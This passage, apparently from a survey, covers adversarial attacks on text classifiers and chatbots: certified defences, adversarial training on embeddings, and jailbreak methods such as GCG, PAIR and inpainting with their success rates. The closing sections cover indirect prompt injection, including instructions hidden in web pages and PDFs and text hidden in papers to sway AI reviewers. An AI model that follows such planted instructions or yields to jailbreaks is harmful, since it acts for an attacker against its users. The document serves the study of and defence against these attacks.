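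The formula also limits the certified distance r. Even if every sample agrees, pʳ must be at least 0.5, so r can be at most 6 when p is 0.9. With that setting, CERT-ED's median certified distance was 6 word edits on two tasks, spam and unreliable news, so at least half the texts in each task reached the limit. Deleting more words would raise the limit, but short texts might then have too little left to classify.

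*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the deletion rate as the text gets longer. With its settings for email, about 23 words survive on average whether the message has 300 words or 1,000. This makes the proof harder, because an attacker who adds words also changes the deletion rate. A second version, AdaptDel+, searches for the best number of surviving words for each range of text lengths.

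| Task | Accuracy without defence | CERT-ED: accuracy | CERT-ED: average certified edits | AdaptDel+: accuracy | AdaptDel+: average certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 69.25% | 58.57% | 0.75 | 56.22% | 0.77 |
| Film reviews | 93.48% | 88.26% | 2.35 | 88.06% | 2.77 |
| Spam | 98.02% | 97.81% | 5.03 | 96.93% | 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 99.16% | 98.20% | 4.94 | 95.09% | 10.69 |

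Film reviews and emails in these collections both average about 230 words, but the certified distances are much larger for email. This is probably because signs of spam are spread throughout a message, while a review's verdict may depend on a few words.

These experiments used RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than current ones, fine-tuned as a classifier. Zhuoqun Huang and colleagues suggest large language models as an application but did not test one. Certifying one text takes 5,000 runs of the model, which would require a lot of computation for a large one. The proof also applies only to models that pick one label from a fixed list, so it could cover a language model used as a spam filter but not a chatbot's free-form answers.

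### Who decides what is on the list

A proof that a model is robust to a set of word substitutions doesn't show that the words are good substitutes. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler had changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it replaced "kid" with "girl". "A kid is running" follows from a sentence about a running kid in a red hat, but "a girl is running" does not, so a model should change its answer. Certifying that the answer stays the same under that substitution would prove that the model makes a mistake.

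The same problem is worse for edit-distance certificates, because they allow any word, including an added "not". Zhuoqun Huang and colleagues acknowledge this but expect it to matter less in tasks such as detecting fake news, which depend on features of the whole text.

Researchers also choose the thresholds. Jin and colleagues chose 50 candidates and a similarity of 0.7 for TextFooler because these values seemed to balance variety against meaning. Removing the sentence-similarity filter lowered BERT's accuracy under attack on one-sentence reviews from 11.5% to 6.2%, but it also let through "their computer animated faces are very diction", where the original had "expressive". Stricter rules make attacks succeed less often. Ebrahimi and colleagues required a word similarity of 0.8 in a word-level version of HotFlip, and with one or two substitutions they fooled a sentiment classifier on only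 2% of the sentences it had labelled correctly. When Morris and colleagues re-tested TextFooler with stricter thresholds, its success rate fell sharply.

Scores are therefore comparable only when the attacks use the same lists, and often they do not. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler beat the genetic attack on film reviews, with a success rate of 99.7% compared with 97.0%, while changing about a third as many words. But TextFooler could choose from up to 50 candidates per word and the genetic attack from 8, so the comparison does not show which search is better. The number of candidates still varies between papers, and *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes a genetic attack that uses ten neighbours per word.

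### Protection against other kinds of edit

A certificate for synonyms does not apply once the attacker misspells a word, because the misspelling is not on the list of allowed synonyms and its vector may lie outside the box that bounds their vectors. Jia and colleagues say that interval bounds could in principle handle typing errors, but each word would then have many more permitted versions.

Training on attacked texts, without a proof of robustness, has given weak protection even against the kind of edit used in the attack. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 of their altered reviews to the training data. The new model classified nearly all of those correctly but was no more robust on new reviews. Retraining BERT on TextFooler's output raised its accuracy under attack on one-sentence reviews from 11.5% to only 18.7%. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested a news classifier against character flips,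 and HotFlip attacks succeeded 98.16% of the time on the ordinary model. The success rate fell to 95.63% after training on random flips, 87.43% after training with noise added to the embeddings, and 69.32% after training on HotFlip's own flips.

Zhuoqun Huang and colleagues ran five attacks on two certified defences to test how protection against some kinds of edit carries over to others. RanMASK blanks out random words, and its certificate covers only replaced words, while CERT-ED's also covers added and deleted ones. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 news stories under attack.

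| Attack | Edits it makes | No defence | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Replaces words with synonyms | 22.1% | 48.5% | 56.1% |
| BERT-Attack | Replaces words | 29.0% | 45.1% | 54.4% |
| DeepWordBug | Changes characters | 43.5% | 47.7% | 56.9% |
| BAE-I | Inserts words | 58.5% | 79.6% | 78.1% |
| CLARE | Replaces, inserts and merges words | 29.5% | 77.3% | 67.9% |

RanMASK did better than CERT-ED against the two attacks that insert words, although its certificate does not cover insertions. A model can therefore resist edits outside its certificate. But part of RanMASK's advantage probably comes from its slowness. The researchers stopped any attack that reached ten minutes and counted it as a failure, and the CLARE attack made an average of 4,253 queries to RanMASK, compared with 8,891 to CERT-ED.

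A model can also resist attacks that make more edits than its certificate covers. TextFooler changed about 13 words in a typical full-length film review to fool BERT, while CERT-ED's median certified distance for such reviews is 2. CERT-ED kept 54.0% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 8.0% for the undefended model. For the median review, the guarantee covers only two edits, and a better attack that makes more edits could lower the accuracy.

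Paraphrases are harder to cover. Po-Sen Huang and colleagues exclude them from their permitted edits. An edit-distance certificate covers any paraphrase within the certified number of edits from the original. But rewording a 20-word sentence can easily take ten edits, and AdaptDel+ certifies an average of fewer than three for an entire film review.

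## Applying norm limits to word vectors

Some researchers apply the norm ball to word embeddings instead of listing permitted edits to the text. Unlike a token, an embedding can change by a tiny amount, so an attack can follow the gradient directly, and adversarial training can work much as it does for images.

### Training on perturbed embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, began by rescaling the embeddings. Otherwise a network could escape a limit of ε by making its embeddings so long that a change of size ε hardly mattered. If v_k is the embedding of word k and f_k is how frequent the word is in the training texts, the normalised embedding is

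$$\bar{v}_k = \frac{v_k - E(v)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(v)}}, \qquad E(v) = \sum_j f_j v_j, \qquad \text{Var}(v) = \sum_j f_j \left(v_j - E(v)\right)^2$$

They then join the normalised embeddings of a text into one long vector s and compute g, the gradient of the log-probability that the network gives to the correct label y. The perturbation is a step of length ε in the direction that lowers this probability fastest:

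$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\varepsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s; \theta)$$

The perturbation r follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the text's word embeddings s, scaled to a fixed L2 norm. It is the L2 counterpart of the fast gradient sign method. A single limit covers the whole text, so the words with the steepest gradients move furthest. Training minimises the sum of the network's loss on s and its loss on s + r. A second version, virtual adversarial training, penalises changes in the network's output probabilities when the embeddings move. It needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled texts.

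| Training | Error rate on film reviews |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.39% |
| Random changes to embeddings, labelled reviews only | 7.20% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% |
| Random changes to embeddings, unlabelled reviews added | 6.78% |
| Virtual adversarial, unlabelled reviews added | 5.91% |

Miyato and colleagues proposed adversarial training on word embeddings "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier", which means making it more accurate on texts it has not seen. They said they no longer intended it as a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. It had mixed results as a regulariser. On unaltered one-sentence reviews, adversarial training reduced the error rate from 17.9% to 16.8%, but virtual adversarial training raised it to 19.1%.

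### No word nearby, or the wrong one

Suppose a classifier uses two-dimensional embeddings and reads the one-word review "good", which it should label positive.

| Word | Embedding | Distance from "good" | Within 0.2? | Within 1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (2.0, 2.0) | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| bad | (1.7, 2.4) | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| great | (2.8, 2.6) | 1.0 | No | Yes |

If the gradient g is (0.3, −0.4), its length is 0.5. With ε at 0.2, the attack adds (−0.12, 0.16) and reaches (1.88, 2.16). No word has that embedding, so no attacker who types text could produce it. Raising ε to 1.0 brings "great" into the ball, but "bad" is already inside by then, so the defender would be training the classifier to label "bad" as positive.

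Real embeddings have the same problem. In the network that Miyato and colleagues trained without adversarial changes, the nearest words to "good" were "great", "decent", "bad" and "excellent", in that order. A limit large enough to include "excellent" would therefore also include "bad". They attribute this to the fact that "good" and "bad" can describe the same nouns. After adversarial training, "bad" dropped to nineteenth place. Training on labelled reviews had pushed the two words apart, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

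The counter-fitted vectors that attackers use to find synonyms would reduce the problem further. But large language models learn their own embeddings, and a defender perturbs those instead.

One way to choose ε is to compare it with the distances between word embeddings. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) measured L∞ distances between the embeddings of words and their misspellings, synonyms and antonyms. In a small demonstration classifier, an ε of 0.0001 was well below the average distance between a word and its misspelling, and an ε of 0.001 reached only the closest synonyms. The comparison is rough because an ε-ball lets every word vector in the text change slightly at once, while a substitution changes one vector by a large amount.

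### Better accuracy, then some robustness

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng et al., 2019) made this kind of training more efficient. Adversarial training with projected gradient descent normally uses only the perturbation from the last step. But the pass through the network at each step also yields a gradient for the network's parameters with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these gradients over all the steps before updating the network once. It raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 78.3 to 79.4, whereas adversarial training on images usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

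Zhu and colleagues also aimed for accuracy rather than security. They still called their attacker "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, because it can change embeddings in ways that no edit could. That would follow if the norm ball contained every permitted edit, but they kept the ball small to preserve the text's meaning, and a small ball excludes most word swaps.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested such methods against real word substitutions. An ordinary BERT classifier of news stories had 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler. Training it with projected gradient descent on the embeddings raised this to 24.8%, while adding attacked texts to the training data raised it to 38.6%. Li and colleagues then modified FreeLB to take more steps and search a larger L2 region. This version improved accuracy under TextFooler by 13.6% over the previous best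 defence, RanMASK, and raised accuracy on unaltered stories by 0.6%. The small radius meant to protect meaning had apparently been limiting the benefit. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) still uses FreeLB as a comparison method, with ε between 0.15 and 0.6.

### Teaching chatbots to refuse

Researchers revived embedding attacks as a way to train large language models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. One standard attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had used a method they called R2D2 to train a model against GCG strings, but finding the strings took a lot of computation.

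*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) replaces the token search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings of the request. Each token's embedding can move by up to ε in L2, where ε is set relative to the average size of the model's embeddings. Because the limit applies to each token separately, longer prompts allow a larger total change. If every token in a 100-token prompt moves by the full ε, the total L2 change is 10ε.

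For each harmful request x, the training data include a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ. The attack looks for the perturbation δ that makes ŷ most likely. Training then changes the parameters θ to minimise

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) + \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third uses ordinary requests x_u and helpful answers y_u to keep the model from learning to refuse everything. Xhonneux and colleagues call this method CAT. They also tested a variant, CAPO, which needs no ordinary conversations because it penalises large departures from the model's original behaviour.

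Making one attacked example takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. A full training run took about 234,000 passes with CAT, 553,000 with CAPO, and 166 million with R2D2. The next table shows how often three text attacks succeeded on 40 harmful requests. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has another language model repeatedly rewrite the request.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
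|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B with CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini with CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The models were not trained on any of these text attacks, and the same fine-tuning without embedding attacks gave almost no protection, so the embedding perturbations seem to matter. Training with them helped much less against PAIR than against GCG, except with CAPO. Across several versions of one small model, the loss under embedding attacks correlated with the loss under GCG (r = 0.99), but that comparison doesn't show whether the same holds for attacks that reword the request.

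Some of the models became less useful. With CAT, Mistral-7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 54.3 to 50.7. Xhonneux and colleagues also put 5,700 MMLU questions to Zephyr-7B in its normal chat format. It refused none before embedding training and 217 afterwards, while the R2D2 version refused 308.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied norm limits to perturbations of a model's activations, the vectors that each layer passes to the next, instead of its embeddings. They expected activations to represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so that training with these perturbations might remove harmful behaviour more thoroughly. Their method, LAT, perturbs four layers at once, with a separate L2 limit for each, and only at the prompt's positions.

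They combined LAT with embedding attacks and compared the result with refusal training that used neither.

| Llama-3-8B | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.7% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training only | 3.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 63.9% |
| With embedding attacks and LAT | 0.9% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 61.3% |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement against GCG and prefilling, but it made PAIR more successful until the perturbations were added. In similar experiments on Llama-2, the method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 and did at least as well on all but one measure. Searching by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts that jailbroke their trained models.

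### Rewording the request

Later tests were less favourable. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues introduced a combined method in *MixAT* (2025) and counted a request as broken if any of several attacks succeeded. By that measure, CAT reduced the share of broken requests on Llama-3-8B only from 90% to 82.5%. GCG's success rate fell from 47.5% to 7.5%, but PAIR's rose from 67.5% to 70%. These figures come from 40 requests and vary a lot between rounds. Three rounds of attacks on one CAT-trained Zephyr model broke 70%, 40% and 55% of the requests.

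MixAT keeps the ball but moves its centre. In about half of its training batches, it first paraphrases the harmful request in a persuasive style and then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases, the permitted inputs are

$$\{x' + \delta : x' \in R(x), \; \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\}$$

The paraphrase makes a large change that a real attacker could make, and the norm ball adds small changes around it. Combining the two reduced the share of broken requests on Llama-3-8B to 25%. The resulting model answered only 40% of the harmless questions in a test for excessive refusal, compared with 98% for the original and 48.4% for the CAT version.

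*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that beat all these defences. The strongest, inpainting, starts from a harmful answer and uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text in any position, to write natural prompts that would lead to it. The paper's own defence, DAT, trains on 16 such prompts for each harmful behaviour and perturbs their embeddings. The table gives success rates on Llama-3-8B for 100 harmful requests.

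| Attack | No defence | CAT | LAT | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39% | 4% | 9% | 8% |
| PAIR | 30% | 13% | 15% | 8% |
| Best-of-N (many random alterations) | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Inpainting | 98% | 88% | 94% | 32% |
| At least one of all attacks tested | 100% | 88% | 94% | 36% |

A version of MixAT that was also trained on GCG strings did somewhat better than CAT, but at least one attack still succeeded for 77% of the requests. All the adversarially trained models were also less helpful. The original Llama-3-8B scored 0.660 on the test for excessive refusal, and the CAT, LAT and DAT versions scored between 0.444 and 0.464.

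Hu and colleagues explain the failures by separating two sources of error. Training on embeddings deals with the first, the worst inputs near each training prompt, but not the second, the many harmful requests in natural language that are near none of those prompts. Putting a request in the past tense or translating it can be enough to move it outside the areas covered by training. A tight limit on ε cannot explain the failures, because they set the radius to infinity and limited the attack only by its number of steps.

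The embedding perturbations still helped against Best-of-N attacks. When Hu and colleagues trained on the inpainting prompts alone, inpainting attacks succeeded only 23% of the time, but Best-of-N attacks succeeded 88%. Adding the perturbations reduced the Best-of-N success rate to 0%.

### Why it might transfer to text

One argument for embedding training is that its attacker is stronger than a real one. It can adjust every token at once and in any direction, so a model that resists it may also resist attacks limited to the few directions that text allows. The results against GCG and Best-of-N fit this view. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives it some mathematical support. For a simplified model, a linear transformer trained on regression problems, the paper proves an upper bound on the error under attacks that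 add to the end of the input, and this bound falls as the radius used in embedding training grows. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues also showed in 2025 that training against added strings of one length can protect against quadratically longer strings.

The opposing argument is that most real attacks fall outside the norm ball. The attack used in training only shifts the vectors of tokens already present, whereas GCG adds tokens and a rewritten request may replace nearly all of them. No ball around the original request contains such additions and rewrites, so any protection against them has to come from how the model generalises. Transfer therefore has to be measured for each kind of attack, and the inpainting results show that it can fail badly.

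Transfer also depends on the task. *SecPO* (2026) tested defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Training Llama-3.1-8B on a fixed set of text attacks reduced the attack success rate to 1.8%. Adding embedding attacks to the training in six different ways gave higher rates, from 2.2% to 7.0%, so the researchers used text attacks in the rest of their experiments. They also noted that the attackers they considered supply text, not embeddings.

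### Attackers who hold the weights

Attackers can supply embeddings directly if a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model, skip the token look-up and feed in any vectors they like. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) found that these embedding attacks produced harmful behaviour more efficiently than text attacks or further training of the model. The attacks also recovered information that developers had tried to remove from models.

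A developer who keeps the weights private can still use embedding attacks as a stress test. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) uses them to approximate the worst that text attacks might do, and treats text attacks as the realistic threat. But CAT's results show that a good score on such a test does not rule out failures on natural rewordings.

Attackers who have a model's weights can change its word vectors continuously, as this threat model assumes, but they have no reason to stay within its norm limit. Researchers originally kept ε small so that an altered picture would look the same to a person, and nobody looks at the vectors inside a language model. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on their own embedding attack, it broke every model they tested, including those they had trained to resist it.

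## Whether an attack on text needs to look normal

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker's text has to look normal. People often read this text, and some researchers argue that an altered text poses no real threat if readers find it odd. Others reply that researchers adopted this requirement from work on images without asking whether attackers need to hide when they use text.

### Attacks that have to convince a reader

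Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, argue that most malicious text is meant for people. Fake news, spam and phishing emails have to get past an automatic filter and then work on their readers. An altered text must therefore be valid, so that people give it the same label as the original, and natural, so that they believe a person wrote it and no program changed it. For example, hate speech loses its purpose if it no longer sounds hateful, and awkward vocabulary in a phishing email makes the recipient suspicious.

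Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a fake news story that Hassan Ali and colleagues got past a detector by changing some of its words. The new version contained names that belong to nobody, such as "Donald Hobo", so it would persuade few readers. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that such texts are not relevant threats. They also left misspellings out of their study because people notice them easily.

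Zhang and colleagues make an exception for training. They accept invalid words and broken grammar if the aim is to make a model more robust, but they expect such texts to do badly against a real system.

Other papers state the requirement without tying it to a particular attacker. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) requires that people not easily notice an attack. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) traces the requirement to work on images by Szegedy and colleagues. Both papers use an automatic measure of distance in place of human judgement, and the second keeps this distance below a limit ε, as in the norm ball.

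*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that "imperceptible" can mean two things for text. A change can be hard to see, like an extra letter in a long word, or it can preserve the meaning, like replacing "terrible" with "horrific". The second sense has little to do with visibility, since anyone can see that "horrific" is a different word.

### Four constraints in place of invisibility

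Morris and colleagues accept that readers can always tell two different texts apart if they compare them. They therefore define a successful attack as one that achieves its goal and also meets a set of constraints, which depend on what the attacker is trying to do. If F is the model, x the original text and x′ the altered one, the attack must satisfy

$$G(F, x') = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad C_i(x, x') = 1 \text{ for every } i$$

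where G checks whether the attack has reached its goal and each C checks one constraint. They sort the constraints into four kinds and illustrate each with a version of "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that breaks it.

| Constraint | What it requires | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
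| Overlap | The characters stay close to the original's | A version with "5umm3r's" and a badly garbled "compare" |
| Non-suspicion | The text appears unmodified | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

The last version keeps the meaning but mixes two periods of English. Shakespeare never used "gonna", which was first recorded in 1806, so a reader who knows Shakespeare's English may suspect that somebody changed the line.

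The semantics constraint is usually meant to keep the correct label unchanged, but preserving meaning does not always do this. For example, if a classifier has to tell modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

Different attackers need different constraints. A student who wants to get a plagiarised paper past a checker has to keep the grammar correct. Requiring the paper to stay close to its source would work against the student, because it would make the paper easier to match. Non-suspicion depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks fine in a small child's homework may look odd in an academic paper. It does not apply to someone who distributes a pirated PDF, because the readers know that the file has been altered and don't mind as long as it still says the same thing.

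### Attackers with nothing to hide

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone could attack only with undetectable changes, and they found no compelling example. A subtle change often helps, because the attacker can deny it more easily or use it for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who cannot find an undetectable change can usually make a visible one, or start from a different input.

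The people watching the pirated boxing match tolerate obvious changes, and real pirates have even re-filmed a television screen. When someone posts intimate pictures to harass a person, the viewers aren't helping the attacker, but they aren't looking for signs of tampering either. These pictures can also change visibly, as long as the victim remains recognisable.

Papers on image attacks often mention a stop sign with tiny alterations that a self-driving car misreads. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants to cause a crash could knock the sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. None of this requires knowledge of machine learning, and a knocked-over sign goes undetected in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway. A classifier that resists invisible changes but misreads unaltered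 signs more often would not obviously make the car safer.

Gilmer and colleagues' main example in text is email spam, which is decades older than the research on small perturbations. Spammers can write a message from scratch, so it need not resemble any original. Gilmer and colleagues single out earlier work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who based their threat model on what spammers were doing at the time. Spammers were deliberately misspelling words that filters associate with spam, and Sculley and colleagues designed a classifier to resist this.

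The fake news example is consistent with this. People who read a fake story have no original to compare it with, so it has to be believable on its own, which is the non-suspicion constraint. Gilmer and colleagues accept that some attackers must avoid suspicion, but they object to requiring that nobody can tell the altered version from an original.

### The attack that changes nothing

Gilmer and colleagues also propose a simple check on any threat model, which they call the **test set attack**. The attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs and hopes that the model gets one wrong. It works against every defence with a nonzero error rate, unless the rules forbid it. If a model makes errors at rate e and the attacker tries k independent inputs, the chance of at least one error is

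$$1 - (1 - e)^k$$

The certified training of Jia and colleagues lowered accuracy on unaltered film reviews from 89% to 81%. An attacker who submits ten such reviews therefore has a 69% chance of finding an error in the ordinary network and an 88% chance in the certified one. People also find errors this way outside laboratories. Users of an app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog posted pictures that had fooled it, including photographs of a granola bar and a traffic cone.

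Goodfellow's dissent, that ease of finding errors matters more than their number, rests partly on the fast gradient sign method. The method picks out a vanishingly small share of all possible pictures, yet it finds an error in most undefended models almost every time. He wanted defenders to estimate how often they would face an attacker and to choose a model accordingly. If a defence costs a points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains b points on attacked ones, it pays off when the share of attacked inputs, q, satisfies

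$$q > \frac{a}{a + b}$$

One image defence would raise overall accuracy only if attacks made up more than 7.1% of inputs. The network of Jia and colleagues lost 8 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary reviews and gained 67.1 under the genetic attack, so it would raise overall accuracy if attackers wrote more than about 11% of the reviews and used only the permitted substitutions. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that defenders can count on attackers to keep to such limits.

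Goodfellow also defended the study of small perturbations as basic research that may later prove useful for security. A post on the Alignment Forum, *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, likewise distinguishes research problems from real threats and suggests that journalists and policymakers often miss the difference. An unsolved problem about how networks work can be worth studying even if no criminal would ever exploit it, but it is a mistake for a paper to present that problem as a real threat.

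### Crude edits against real filters

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (2022) applies the security argument to text. Chen, Gao and colleagues think researchers have mixed up four uses of adversarial text: exposing security problems, testing a model on unusual inputs, explaining its decisions and producing extra training data. Small, clean edits make sense for training data, but someone who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and be understood, and has no reason to limit the number of edits.

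Chen and colleagues criticise three other common assumptions. Many attacks need the model's probabilities, but a real filter only accepts or rejects a message. Many need hundreds of attempts per text, and many rely on thesauruses or language models that an ordinary troll would not use. Chen and colleagues therefore put fooling the filter, keeping the malicious meaning and making few attempts ahead of small changes and good writing.

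They also changed the test data. Most earlier papers attacked tasks such as rating film reviews, where a wrong label does little harm. Advbench, the collection they assembled, has two datasets for each of five tasks: detecting unreliable news, fake product reviews, abusive posts, spam and sensitive information.

Chen and colleagues' attack, ROCKET, imitates what ordinary users do. It adds words typical of harmless texts, then makes random typing errors until the filter accepts the text or it runs out of attempts. They drew these rules from sources including real posts and the experience of people who work on filters. They contrast ROCKET with PWWS, a synonym attack that turned "toaster" into "wassailer" in one abusive message. They suggest that a real attacker would just put a space inside the swear word and add some friendly words at the end.

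The table compares ROCKET with five published attacks, all run against BERT with access only to the model's decisions. It gives success rates on one dataset per task, with the average number of queries to the model in brackets.

| Task | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable news | 0.4% (1,294) | 7.0% (3,967) | 7.2% (300) |
| Fake product reviews | 9.0% (740) | 43.0% (1,625) | 38.7% (219) |
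| Abusive posts | 10.4% (78) | 56.8% (139) | 72.4% (19) |
| Spam | 0.2% (962) | 2.2% (4,336) | 1.1% (60) |
| Sensitive information | 23.9% (95) | 90.3% (141) | 84.5% (21) |

BERT-Attack had the highest success rate on five of the ten datasets and ROCKET on only four, but ROCKET needed far fewer queries and kept the message intact. Three people rated whether each altered text still carried its malicious meaning, from 0 to 2. For abusive posts, ROCKET averaged 1.98 and BERT-Attack 0.35, so most of BERT-Attack's successes were no longer clearly abusive. Dyrmishi and colleagues would call those texts invalid, and Chen and colleagues reject them too.

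ROCKET's texts look abnormal. Its abusive posts gained about 45 grammatical errors each, and their edit distance from the originals averaged more than 1,000 characters, although posts in that dataset average only 14 words. Most of this comes from adding the same friendly word 180 times. Even so, a language model rated the altered posts as more fluent than the originals, so an automatic fluency score can miss problems that are obvious to a reader. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because such models have learned from a lot of informal writing, but the repetition could also explain it, since a word that has already appeared a hundred times is easy to predict.

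Defences built for synonym attacks did badly against crude edits. Chen and colleagues tested one that replaces rare words with common ones. It undid 85% of TextFooler's successful changes to abusive posts, but only about 13% of ROCKET's.

These results come from a single model, BERT, and no attack succeeded on more than 6.5% of the messages in either spam dataset, so they do not show that crude edits work everywhere. Chen and colleagues also concede that spam and fake news are better at getting the response their senders want when they read naturally, and they would give up naturalness only where it conflicts with the attacker's main goals. Dyrmishi and colleagues concede that the right criteria depend on the threat model and that human judgement matters less for systems that neither involve nor affect people. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which attackers are common. Abuse with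 added spaces and misspellings is easy to find online, but a convincing fake story that has fooled a detector may never be discovered.

### When the person typing is the attacker

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and Choquette-Choo, 2023) studies jailbreaks in which the chatbot's user is the attacker. The attacker both writes the prompt and reads the answer, so nobody has to be deceived and the prompt can look like anything. There is also no original prompt for it to resemble.

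Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why attacks on text are harder to define than norm-bounded attacks on images. An image attack has to stay close to the original because a large change to the picture could change the correct answer. A harmful answer is unwanted whatever the prompt was, so limiting how far the prompt can change would serve no purpose. But without any limit, it is unclear what should count as an attack. For example, someone could ask a model to repeat a harmful passage included in the prompt, and the output would be harmful without revealing any new weakness.

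Scoring is also harder, because someone has to decide whether a free-form answer is harmful, whereas a program can check whether a label is wrong. Researchers first searched answers for set phrases and now mostly use another language model as the judge. These judges make mistakes, and some count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing dangerous. A defence that filters answers with a model much like the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still fail wherever the judge is wrong. Researchers also have to check that the model remains useful, since it could be perfectly safe by refusing everything.

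The norm ball let image researchers use gradients to maximise a loss, and it allowed proofs. Rando and colleagues see little hope of equally principled defences for chatbots as long as harm has no formal definition and the set of possible inputs has no boundary. Many leading models are also closed to outsiders, and their developers update them without notice, so two teams may not be testing the same system. Rando and colleagues report that a determined attacker can still make most models produce harmful output.

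Rando and colleagues also set out opposing views. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could have limited attackers to a prefix of fixed length, much as they once limited pixel changes, but mostly chose not to. Another is that the task has become simpler, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, while an image classifier must recognize guacamole and never mistake a cat for it. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so it is still hard to show that a model will never reveal it. They want researchers to state whether a paper is exposing a real danger or advancing scientific understanding. For scientific work, they still recommend narrow, well-defined problems modeled on the norm ball.

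### Instructions planted in a document

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only needs to put text where an AI agent will read it, such as a web page, an email or a database. The user may read the same material, so the attacker may have a reason to make the text look normal.

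Whether an agent should follow an instruction in a document depends on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The agent should treat the sentence as content if the user wants a summary, but obey it if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. The text is the same in both cases, so no measure of the text alone can separate them.

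Chang and colleagues also distinguish between whether the user's view of the document shows the instruction and whether a person could understand it once it is shown. The word "imperceptible" conflates the two. A plain English instruction is hidden but readable if it is in a part of a web page that browsers do not display. A coded string in the middle of the page is visible, but a person could not read it. Showing the user everything that the agent receives would expose an attack that relies on hiding, but the user might still fail to understand it or see that it was harmful.

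Attackers often don't need to make planted text look natural, because it is enough that the system takes in the instructions and the user does not inspect them (*CrackedPDFs*, 2026). PDF files allow this because the text that software extracts can differ from what appears on screen, a gap that *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) examines. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), some researchers have hidden text in their own papers to get favourable reviews from AI systems.

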